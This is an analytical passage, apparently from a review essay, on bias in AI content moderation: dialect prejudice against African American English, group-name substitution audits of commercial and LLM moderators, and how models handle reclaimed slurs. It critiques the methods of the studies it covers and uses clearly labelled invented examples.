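Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied this design to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted it from an older method in linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Their main set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English.

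The researchers put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They then did the same with the translation. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the original and 1% after the translation, it associates that word twice as strongly with the original, though neither version mentions race. The researchers repeated this over many pairs and with several wordings of the prompt.

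The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. For GPT-4, the words most strongly associated with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its top words were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English.

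Hofmann and colleagues did not test moderation, but the association they found probably affects some moderation decisions, because "aggressive" and "rude" are close to the criteria in many moderation policies. A model that associates a writer with rudeness might still apply a narrow rule against threats correctly.

The findings also suggest that bias can come from pretraining, not just from labels like those used to train older classifiers. In pretraining, a language model learns from huge amounts of web text, before it learns from people's ratings of its answers. Hofmann and colleagues argue that this text contains stereotypes about the dialect, including parodies of it, and that developers filter these out much less thoroughly than open racism. They did not trace particular associations to particular texts, so this remains an inference. If it's right, relabelling moderation data would leave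 some of the bias in place.

Later training didn't fix the bias in their experiments. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, gave more positive answers about African Americans than GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect were not clearly better. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) suggests that such training can even add to the bias. It found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often scored standard English higher than a matching text in African American English.

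In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers. This suggests that models won't necessarily treat a dialect fairly once they understand it.

### When the pairs don't match

Matched texts answer the objection about swearing only if the translations keep the swear words. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined the translated tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. They found that in over 10% of cases the original contained a larger number of common swear words than the translation, even though the crowdworkers who translated the tweets had instructions to leave swear words alone, apart from one slur.

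The translations were also more formal, partly because the instructions told workers to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and spell out abbreviations. One worker turned a blunt "swerve" into "I would request you that you stop", so a model could reasonably rate the original as ruder.

Hofmann and colleagues' main conclusion probably holds despite this, because they also tested individual features of the dialect, such as "be" for habitual actions, "ain't", and "-in" for "-ing", and each one evoked the stereotypes by itself. The size of the effect is less certain.

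Harvey and colleagues prefer texts from people who speak the dialects. Failing that, they recommend Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English using rules based on linguists' records of each dialect. They advise against translating with a language model because it tends to exaggerate. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a small GPT-5 model to translate, but a native speaker checked every translation for meaning, naturalness and added stereotypes. A single checker could have missed some errors.

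### One harmless sentence, written twice

Suppose a platform bans attacks and threats, and a model receives these two posts:

- "My brother be working late, so he ain't seen the game yet."
- "My brother usually works late, so he hasn't seen the game yet."

Both should stay up. If the model flags only the first, that is an error, but it isn't yet evidence of bias, because models sometimes give different answers to the same post and any single sentence may have some odd effect. The evidence has to come from many pairs. Here is an invented result for 500 harmless ones:

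| | Standard version flagged | Standard version permitted |
|---|---|---|
| African American English version flagged | 5 | 20 |
| African American English version permitted | 5 | 470 |

The false positive rate is 5% for African American English (25 of 500) and 2% for standard English (10 of 500). Both versions got the same verdict in 475 pairs, so the gap comes from the other 25. In those, the model flagged only the African American English version 20 times and only the standard version five times. If dialect made no difference, we would expect a roughly even split, and a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about four times in 1,000.

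That would be good evidence that something about the first versions caused extra flags. To test whether the dialect was the cause, the tester could add misspelled standard English and informal standard English to the comparison. If those also raised the false positive rate to 5%, the model probably over-flags unusual or casual writing in general. This would still hurt people who write in the dialect, but the remedy might be different.

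The test also needs pairs that break the rules, because without them a model that permitted everything would look perfectly fair. A model might also flag too many of a dialect's speakers' harmless posts while failing to protect them from threats written in that dialect.

A sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday" is harder to judge. A test for dialect bias would normally hold swearing constant, but here the swear word is part of how the dialect forms the phrase, so removing it would remove the feature being tested. Whether the model should flag the sentence depends on the platform's policy. Flagging it is a mistake if the platform bans only attacks. If the platform bans all profanity, the model is right to flag it, and any complaint about unfairness should go to the people who wrote the rule.

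Hofmann and colleagues point out that matched pairs can miss some bias because they hold the topic constant. In real life, topics vary with dialect, and a model may also treat the topics associated with a dialect unfairly. The researchers therefore also ran their tests on about 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, with broadly the same results.

### What an audit of commercial services found

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest relevant study of moderation itself, *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They then read a sample of 928 texts that the services had wrongly flagged and sorted them by apparent cause.

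Dialect accounted for 7% of these errors at Amazon and OpenAI, 6% at Microsoft, 5% at Perspective and 1% at Google. These figures are shares of the errors, not the rates at which the services flag harmless posts in dialect. If a service wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless posts, and seven of the 100 are in African American English, its false positive rate for the dialect depends on how many of the 1,000 posts are in it. If 20 are, the rate is 35%, far above the overall 10%. If 100 are, the rate is 7%, slightly below the overall rate. Hartmann and colleagues don't report how many of the harmless posts were in the dialect.

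Google's 1% is not reassuring either, because dialect errors may just be a small part of a very large total. Its service wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless texts in one data set and 77% in another. Of the five services, it was also the one whose documentation described it as a fine-tuned language model, which makes it the most similar to the systems platforms are adopting now.

The samples were also small. With an average of about 186 errors per service, 7% is around 13 texts. People who looked for dialect errors found them in commercial products, but the audit had no matched pairs, so it doesn't show how much more often those products flag one dialect than another.

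### Regional Arabic, and a score that can hide bias

The same remark can take several regional forms in languages other than English, too. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three small language models on 60 language varieties, including nine of Arabic. They produced the Arabic versions by machine-translating English statements that people had rated for harmful intent. The models then rated how toxic each statement was.

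The study scores models on "dialectal consistency", which is 100% minus the average absolute difference in accuracy between the standard variety and each dialect. For Arabic, the three models scored 95.7%, 98.0% and 98.7%. Two of them did best on North Mesopotamian Arabic, which is spoken mainly in Iraq, rather than on the standard variety.

These high scores don't rule out bias, because accuracy combines two kinds of error. Suppose a model rates 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements in each variety:

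| | Harmless statements flagged | Toxic statements missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| Regional dialect | 80 | 20 | 50% |

Its consistency would be 100%, even though it flags harmless statements four times as often in the dialect. An accuracy of 50% is realistic, since the models matched the human ratings only about half the time across all varieties.

Another weakness is that the study doesn't describe native speakers checking the Arabic translations. A machine translation may be closer to standard Arabic than what people from Baghdad or Cairo would post. If so, the models had an easier test than they would face on a real platform. Faisal and colleagues did ask a speaker from Dhaka to rephrase the Bengali statements aloud, and something similar for Arabic would make the result more convincing.

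### What is known about current models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), the closest test of recent models, gave 19 models matching texts in standard and African American English. Eighteen rated the speakers of African American English as more toxic, with an average score increase of 0.091, and all 19 rated them as angrier. The effects varied considerably, and 121 of 304 comparisons across all models and questions were statistically significant.

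*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion detectors it tested falsely detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in tweets with many features of African American English. Moderation models often have to judge a post's tone, so one that made the same mistake could unfairly flag a cheerful post and wrongly give hostility as the reason.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested how filters that screen requests to image generators handle five English dialects. One filter was 28 percentage points more likely to block harmless requests in Chicano English, a variety spoken mainly by Mexican Americans, than in standard English. Another was about two points less likely to catch toxic requests in one of the dialects. Adding a similar amount of misspelling to standard English did not reproduce the overall pattern, which suggests that dialect was the cause. For Indian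 English, however, the gaps were close to zero. A platform therefore can't assume that a result for one filter or dialect will hold for another.

None of these studies gave a current general-purpose model a platform's written policy and the same harmless posts in two dialects, then compared the false positive rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that the broader research on how models handle the dialect has mostly relied on synthetic texts or texts with little context. It is still reasonable to suspect that current models over-flag African American English, but Sap and colleagues' 46.3% is not a measurement of those models.

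A written policy might reduce the problem, because the model has to find a broken rule instead of rating a person. But the models that Zhang and colleagues tested often flagged mild or joking language that their instructions told them to allow. A platform could also copy Sap and colleagues' experiment by adding a note about the dialect to the policy prompt. It would then have to check that the model had become better at telling harmless posts from harmful ones. In tests on reclaimed slurs, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that one guard model improved because it became less likely to flag posts in general, including those that deserved it.

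## Naming a group: how verdicts change with the identity mentioned

A model's verdict can change with the group a post is about, even when every other word stays the same. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. The systems often disagreed about identical sentences, and how much they disagreed depended on the group.

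### Changing one word

Fasching and Lelkes used substitution, which works like the matched texts for dialect but is easier to scale. A researcher writes a sentence with a gap, such as "All ___ are great people", and a program fills the gap with one group after another. Only the group changes, so any consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the group's name or from how it combines with the rest of the sentence.

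Hartmann and colleagues, who used substitution in their audit of commercial services, had to assume that no group's name interacts in a special way with the sentence around it. That assumption fails for one of the phrases Fasching and Lelkes used, "need to go back to where they came from". The phrase is a familiar attack on immigrants but hardly makes sense when said of blind people, so a model that scored the two differently might be correct.

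### Seven systems, 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes built their hostile sentences from four parts:

| Part | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | 2 | "All", "Some" |
| Group | 125 | Christians, refugees, graduate students, various slurs |
| Hostile phrase | 54 | "are a plague on society", "don't fit in here" |
| Ending | 70, or none | "and they need to be purged" |

Every combination appears once, which gives 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences. (The paper reports 55 phrases, but its total matches 54.) About 379,000 more sentences are positive or neutral about the same groups.

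Three of the systems return scores without a prompt: OpenAI's moderation endpoint (omni-moderation-latest), a similar endpoint from Mistral, and Perspective API. The other four are general-purpose models from 2024, namely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 24.11 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers gave these four a short prompt asking them to rate hate speech from 1 to 10 and decide whether to flag the text. The prompt didn't define hate speech, because the researchers wanted to see how each model interpreted the term.

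On a common scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's endpoint gave the hostile sentences an average of 0.943 and Perspective gave them 0.514. These are the averages that six of the systems gave for two of the groups, with the same hostile phrases each time:

| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
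| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 |

OpenAI's endpoint scored hostility towards Christians almost twice as high as the same hostility towards "woke people", while Mistral's scored the two almost the same. The systems' scores differed least for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race, and most for groups defined by education or by a special interest, such as animal rights activists.

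Some of these gaps are hard to interpret because the scores don't all measure the same thing. An endpoint's score is its confidence that a text falls into a forbidden category, the general-purpose models rated how extreme the hatred was, and Perspective measures toxicity. Two systems could both flag a sentence that one scores 0.9 and the other 0.5, so differences within one column of the table are less reliable than differences within one row.

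The score at which a model flagged a sentence also varied, which matters because platforms act on verdicts. Mistral's endpoint flagged sentences above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. For the general-purpose models, the cut-off also depended on the group. Mistral Large started flagging sentences about Christians at around 0.4 and about Asians at around 0.5. Claude flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, whatever rating it gave the sentence.

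The choice of prompt probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers were very consistent across prompts. But Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences with slurs, so its averages leave out many of the harshest cases.

Large platforms don't say which models they use, but in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching calls it "highly likely" that they use these systems or similar ones, or are seriously considering them. If so, a platform could change how well it protects a group just by switching vendors.

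### Praise with a slur in it

Some of the positive sentences took the form "All [slur] are great people". With the most severe anti-Black slur, they had an average score of 0.616 across the seven systems. Claude scored positive sentences with anti-Black slurs between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.018 and 0.142.

Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as implicit hate speech, so in their view OpenAI's endpoint missed them. That seems right for a platform that bans slurs outright. A platform that allows reclaimed slurs would need to know who was speaking, and the sentences don't include that information.

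Positive sentences without slurs scored below 0.02 on most systems, but around 0.1 on Mistral's endpoint and Perspective. Mistral's endpoint gave more than 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, although a platform could reasonably ban praise for the Klan. Mistral's endpoint also gave averages above 0.1 to praise for blind people, which is harder to defend, even though 0.1 is far below its cut-off for a flag.

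### Whose permitted speech gets flagged

Fasching and Lelkes mostly studied sentences that a platform might well want to remove. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at texts that should stay up. They define speech suppression as a ratio:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about a group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

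If a service wrongly flags 5% of all permitted texts but 10% of those about Muslims, the value for Muslims is 2. A value of 1 means the group is treated the same as the data set as a whole. For services that return only scores, the researchers divided the group's median score on permitted texts by the overall median.

They ran about 544,000 ordinary posts and comments, and about 24,000 longer texts, through five services. Most of the longer texts were summaries of films and television episodes, which they chose because people increasingly use generative models for creative writing. These were the worst-affected groups, out of nine:

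| Service | Ordinary posts | Longer, mostly creative texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude with Anthropic's moderation prompt (flags) | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google's service (scores) | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
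| Perspective API (scores) | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

Texts about non-Christian religions had the most consistently high rates of wrong flags. Proebsting and colleagues used a regression to adjust for a text's length, its type and the other groups it concerned. The odds that OpenAI's endpoint, Claude or Llama Guard would wrongly flag a text were still about three to five times as high when it concerned a non-Christian religion.

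A high ratio can go with a low error rate. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 20% of permitted posts but only 3% of permitted longer texts. A ratio of 2.19 for posts about non-Christian religions therefore means a false positive rate of roughly 44%, while 5.05 for longer texts about men means roughly 15%. Claude's result for ordinary posts should be treated with caution, because multiplying the paper's overall false positive rate of 0.6 by the ratio of 1.97 for posts about white people gives an impossible rate of 118%.

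In ordinary posts, marginalised groups usually fared worse than their dominant counterparts, except for race. The longer texts showed no such clear pattern. The researchers also read 50 of each service's errors on each kind of text and found that the subjects differed. For the OpenAI endpoint, 42 of the 50 errors on ordinary posts involved politics, while 29 of the 50 on longer texts involved violence, often in the plots of films rated suitable for 13-year-olds in the United States.

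This probably explains part of the result for men. If films about men contain more shootings, a service that flags shootings too readily will flag those films more often, regardless of how it treats the word "men". Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that their film and television data can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the plot.

When the services wrongly flagged a text, the category they gave often matched a stereotype. They were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

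### How a group's name becomes a cue for abuse

A classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse, just as it can a dialect, because people often name a group to attack it. Hartmann and colleagues took HateXplain sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups and found that 85% were labelled "hate speech". If 850 of 1,000 training posts containing the word "gay" are hateful, a classifier can get 85% of them right by flagging the word. It may then give a high score to "I'm gay and proud of it".

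The errors that Hartmann and colleagues examined fit this explanation. Neutral sentences flagged mainly because they named a group made up 27% of the false positives they examined from Microsoft, 20% from Amazon, 18% from Google, 15% from OpenAI and 6% from Perspective.

Sony PlayStation ran into the same problem. Ratnakar Pawar, a machine learning engineer at the company, said at a conference at Stanford that its classifiers scored "celebratory identity speech", meaning positive mentions of protected groups, as likely to be discriminatory (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). The classifiers had learned from previously moderated content in which those groups often appeared in discriminatory remarks.

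Sony used language models to write more training examples based on its old moderation data. The new examples were more varied, and they balanced toxic and harmless mentions of each group. In the invented case above, adding 700 harmless posts with the word "gay" would make the numbers of toxic and harmless posts containing it equal, so the word alone would no longer predict the label. Sony also chose separate measures for each protected group and kept people involved at every stage.

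Bernard reports that false positives affecting minority communities fell without a corresponding rise in false negatives, but he gives no figures. He adds that the classifiers may have been the older kind. Other game companies have reason to check for the same fault. *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection*, by Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues, offers a data set for finding words that lead a game chat model to overestimate toxicity, and tests it on a model from Ubisoft.

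More balanced training data may not be enough. OpenAI trained its endpoint on short template sentences with different groups filled in. When Proebsting and colleagues tested it on similar templates, the endpoint wrongly flagged almost no sentences about most groups, but LGBT terms still had a ratio of 3.59. Non-Christian religions had a ratio of 0.1 on the templates but 2.19 on ordinary posts. The endpoint seems to have learned to ignore a religion's name in a simple sentence but still treats ordinary posts about that religion unfairly.

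### Do invented sentences say anything about real posts?

That result supports an objection to substitution. Hardly anyone writes "Some graduate students are a plague on society, and they need to be purged", a sentence produced by Fasching and Lelkes's template. Seventy of every 71 hostile sentences have an added ending, and many of these endings call for violence or exclusion, so the averages are a poor guide to verdicts on mild insults. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that templates miss coded language, new slang and cultural references.

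*HateBench* (2025) found that detectors could perform differently on machine-generated and human-written texts about the same group, possibly because the two kinds of text use different words.

Hartmann and colleagues partly answered the objection by swapping the group named in real posts from HateXplain as well as in templates. The effects varied more in the real posts, as we might expect when the surrounding words matter. But terms for LGBT people raised the scores on every service in both the posts and the templates, so for that group at least, the bias wasn't an artefact of the templates.

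Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, avoided invented sentences altogether. They took sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and ran them through three guard models:

| Guard model | Flagged when mentioning cisgender people | Flagged when mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | 33.0% | 48.1% |
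| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Substitution changes only the identity term, whereas real sentences about different groups also differ in their other words. All the sentences in this comparison had already triggered at least one older filter. One of those filters, a list of sexual terms, matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. The guard models might have reacted to the sexual terms rather than to the identity mentioned.

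Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were unnecessary, but the figure isn't a general error rate for the guard models, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

### Tests on models from 2026

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) report a substitution test they ran in September 2026. They inserted the names of seven groups into 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. They tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese developers. Each model scored above 95% on HateCheck when hateful and harmless cases were weighted equally.

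Most of the differences in false positives disappeared when the wording was the same for every group. When the wording varied, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. With only 96 harmless templates, though, the test could easily miss small differences.

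Three models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax had no clear gap. Researchers first reported this weakness in 2021, in an older kind of classifier.

The models' rationales changed along with their verdicts. Hy4 called "I really can't stand trans people like you" hate speech because it targeted people for their gender identity. When the sentence said "women" instead, Hy4 called it personal dislike of a specific individual. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others.

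Some of these verdicts are defensible. GLM treated a threat to murder "that woman" as an exaggerated outburst at one person, but treated the same threat to "that trans person" as hate speech. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to a protected characteristic, so changing the group's name may change more of the meaning than substitution tests assume. This defense doesn't cover Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

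Newer models still disagree about identical texts. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave a range of models the same items from seven safety data sets. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence in which someone disclosed something about themselves, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small, older models, but the newer gpt-5.4-mini still missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Hu didn't vary the group within a sentence, so these figures show disagreement between models, not bias against any group.

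### Bias or policy?

Platforms also treat groups differently on purpose. Hate speech rules usually protect people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, not for refusing vaccines or going to graduate school. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech this way too, so it makes sense that hostile sentences averaged 0.822 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.500 for interest groups. The gap is a fault only if the platform intended to protect both kinds of group equally.

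A platform's policy can also exempt harmless mentions of a group. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) includes a rule instructing the model to permit posts where a protected identity appears in "purely benign self-identification", and to check this before the rules on hate speech. If a model with that rule flagged "I'm gay and proud of it", the verdict would contradict the platform's policy.

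To test how far policy explains their results, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. DeepSeek still permitted the threat to murder "that woman", on the grounds that it didn't target her for belonging to a protected group.

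The definition also lists national and ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigration status. When the prompt included the definition, Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its rationales cited the absence of immigrants from the list. Those verdicts are errors under HateCheck's labels, though they arguably follow the definition in the prompt. A platform that wants to protect immigrants could try adding immigration status to its list, but including sex in the definition did not close the gap for women.

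## Slurs that are not attacks: reclaimed use, quotation and counterspeech

If a group's ordinary name can trigger a false positive, a slur for that group is even more likely to do so. People use slurs without attacking anyone. Members of a targeted group may reclaim a slur by using it among themselves to express pride or closeness. Other people quote a slur to report an insult, or repeat a hateful claim to rebut it, which is called counterspeech.

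When a post quotes someone, the text usually shows it. The author of the bus post, for example, says that a man on the bus made the remark. Reclaimed use is often harder to recognize because the text contains no such sign. One post that researchers collected from social media consists of the word "this", a slur for Black people and "DOUBLED DOWN????". It could be banter or abuse, depending on who wrote it and about whom, and neither is clear from the text.

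### Nine systems and 300 posts

Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang tested how eight systems based on language models handle such posts, with Perspective API for comparison, in *Policy Over Purpose*. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here an anti-gay slur) and the b-word, a slur against women. Each system had to decide whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Some systems can't answer that question directly, so the researchers translated their usual outputs:

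| System | Output | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, WildLlama | A label and a rationale | If the label says so |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A label and a rationale, besides its usual scores | If the label says so |
| ShieldGemma | The probability that the post breaks a written policy | Above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe or unsafe | If unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a request is harmful | If harmful |
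| Perspective API | An "identity attack" score | From 0.7 |

The systems agreed poorly with the majority votes of people from the affected communities. With all three slurs combined, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word. On the n-word, every system except Llama 3.1, which reached 0.04, scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

About 59% of the posts were labelled reclaimed by majority vote, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of 0.59. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its accuracy was 0.37.

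Llama Guard also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. This seems inconsistent with its own policy, which defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, because a friendly use of a slur does neither. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs, so it may be following its policy correctly when it flags a reclaimed one. In that case, the policy is at fault for making no exception for reclaimed use.

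### A higher score without better judgment

One remedy is to write the exception into the policy. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1, which here measures how well a system finds reclaimed posts, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Most of this gain probably came from ShieldGemma becoming more lenient in general.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model gives these violation scores to ten posts:

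- Six reclaimed posts: 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.80
- Four derogatory posts: 0.40, 0.56, 0.72 and 0.90

The model permits everything below 0.5. Now lower every score by 0.1:

| | Reclaimed posts permitted | Derogatory posts permitted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.44 |
| Scores lowered by 0.1 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 |

The model ranks the ten posts in the same order as before, but F1 improves considerably because most of the posts are reclaimed uses and the model had been flagging too many of them. However, one more derogatory post now stays up.

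With the exemption, ShieldGemma's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This difference is weak evidence that the exemption helped the model distinguish the two, because the falls were almost equal for the n-word (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the scores of derogatory posts fell more. The final F1 was 0.64, below the 0.74 that always answering "reclaimed" would give.

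The general-purpose models received a longer prompt that defined both kinds of use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. Gemma 2 corrected more errors than it introduced on all three slurs. So definitions can help, but a platform would have to test them on its own model and count both the derogatory and the reclaimed posts that the model newly permits.

### Rationales in the prompt's own words

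The definitions changed the rationales more consistently than the verdicts. Chance and Chang ranked the words most characteristic of the rationales for each slur. Without definitions, rationales for reclaimed uses of the b-word contained words such as "affectionately" and "playful". With definitions, "affectionately" disappeared, and the leading words for all three slurs were "identity", "camaraderie", "express" and "pride". Three of these come directly from the prompt's definition of reclaimed use.

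The word "reclamatory" is the clearest example of copying. Only the longer prompt contained it, and it appeared among the top words only when the models received that prompt. It was then the most characteristic word in rationales for calling the n-word *derogatory*.

This is less damning than it sounds, because counting words can't detect negation, as the researchers point out. "Positive" ranked high in the same rationales because the models wrote that there was no positive intent. They may likewise have written that a use was not reclamatory, which is a valid way to apply a definition. The shorter prompt also influenced the results, since it listed "sexualization" and "counter speech" as possible contexts and both turned up among the characteristic words.

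Still, this kind of rationale would be little use to a reviewer. "The author expresses pride and camaraderie" could be attached to almost any post the model has decided to permit. A rationale that cites a laughing emoji or an affectionate phrase at least gives the reviewer something to check. Different models also wrote very similar rationales even when their verdicts differed, so the wording hid real disagreement.

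Without the definitions, the models also had trouble identifying which group had reclaimed the n-word. Their rationales mentioned "communities" and "empowerment" but rarely Black people, although they did name LGBTQ people and women for other slurs.

### What the annotators were asked

The study's weakest point is its comparison between people and models. The posts and labels come from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), whose title abbreviates "if you know, you know". Annotators in that earlier study were told to assume that each post's author belonged to the group in question, then identify the kind of reclamation, if any.

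The shorter prompt gave the models no such instruction. Only the longer prompt told them to assume that the author was a member of the community, and the systems with fixed outputs never received that assumption at all. This matters because the annotators' own judgments changed drastically with the author's identity. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech:

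| Slur | Would report if the author belongs to the group | Would report if the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 24% | 54% |
| F-word | 29% | 56% |
| B-word | 41% | 56% |

A model that flags a post containing the n-word without information about its author may therefore give the same result as annotators who assume an outsider wrote it. Perspective's scores largely fit this pattern. On average, they differed from the share of annotators who would report an n-word post by 0.42 when the annotators assumed the author was Black, but by 0.14 when they assumed someone else wrote it.

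The longer prompt thus changed both the definitions and the assumption about the author, so any improvement could have come from either. A third prompt with only the assumption would have separated their effects. The negative result is more reliable, because even with both changes, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama did no better than a program that always answers "reclaimed".

The labels have problems too. Chance and Chang counted a use as derogatory when annotators chose "neither" of the two kinds of reclamation, but some posts are neither reclaimed nor derogatory. One jokes about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, using the British slang word for them. Another, labelled for the b-word, is about an actual dog. A use can also be both reclaimed and derogatory, since members of a group sometimes insult each other. For the n-word, annotators chose "neither" 161 times but judged the use derogatory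 276 times, so at least 115 of the derogatory judgments must concern uses that the same annotator had classed as a form of reclamation.

The annotators also barely agreed with each other. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two judges. Alpha for whether a slur was reclaimed at all was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models matched the majority best on the b-word, where annotators agreed most, and worst on the n-word, where annotators agreed no more than they would by chance. Some of the apparent bias against Black users' language may therefore be noise in the labels. With 100 posts per slur, a kappa slightly below zero is also hard to distinguish from zero.

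The researchers recruited only 21 labellers, six to nine per slur, through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers. They don't claim that the group is representative. They argue that the labellers' disagreement is itself the finding, because members of a community differ about their own words, and a platform that hires a few of them can't expect a single correct answer. This seems right, but it also makes the majority vote an imprecise measure of the models' errors.

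Nearly half of the posts (141 of 300) came from DynaHate, a collection written to fool hate speech classifiers, so the systems may do better on ordinary posts.

### Which systems the results describe

The models are mostly from 2024, and none of the general-purpose ones is close to the best available now, so the result can't be extended to current models without a new test. But the problem may persist in newer models, since reclaimed slurs accounted for most of GLM's false positives about Black people in Wang and Song's test.

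WildGuard, like most guard models, screens conversations with chatbots. Asking whether a social media post is a "harmful request" makes little sense, because a post is not a request. WildGuard's 100% failure rate therefore doesn't show that it is bad at its intended job, but it does show what could happen if a platform replaced Perspective with a guard model without checking what the model was made for.

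The rationales credited to OpenAI's moderation endpoint are more puzzling, because the endpoint normally returns scores without explanations. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can request these scores alongside generated text, but a separate model writes that text. Chance and Chang say only that the endpoint produced its labels through an "integrated configuration" and that it shares a base model with GPT-4o.

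A general-purpose model probably wrote both the labels and the rationales, which would explain why the endpoint and GPT-4o reacted so similarly to the definitions. If so, the study found no evidence that prompts can steer the endpoint itself. The endpoint's own scores, which the researchers analysed separately, are better evidence of how it behaves. Many reclaimed posts received high scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory uses of the b-word scored close to zero for hate.

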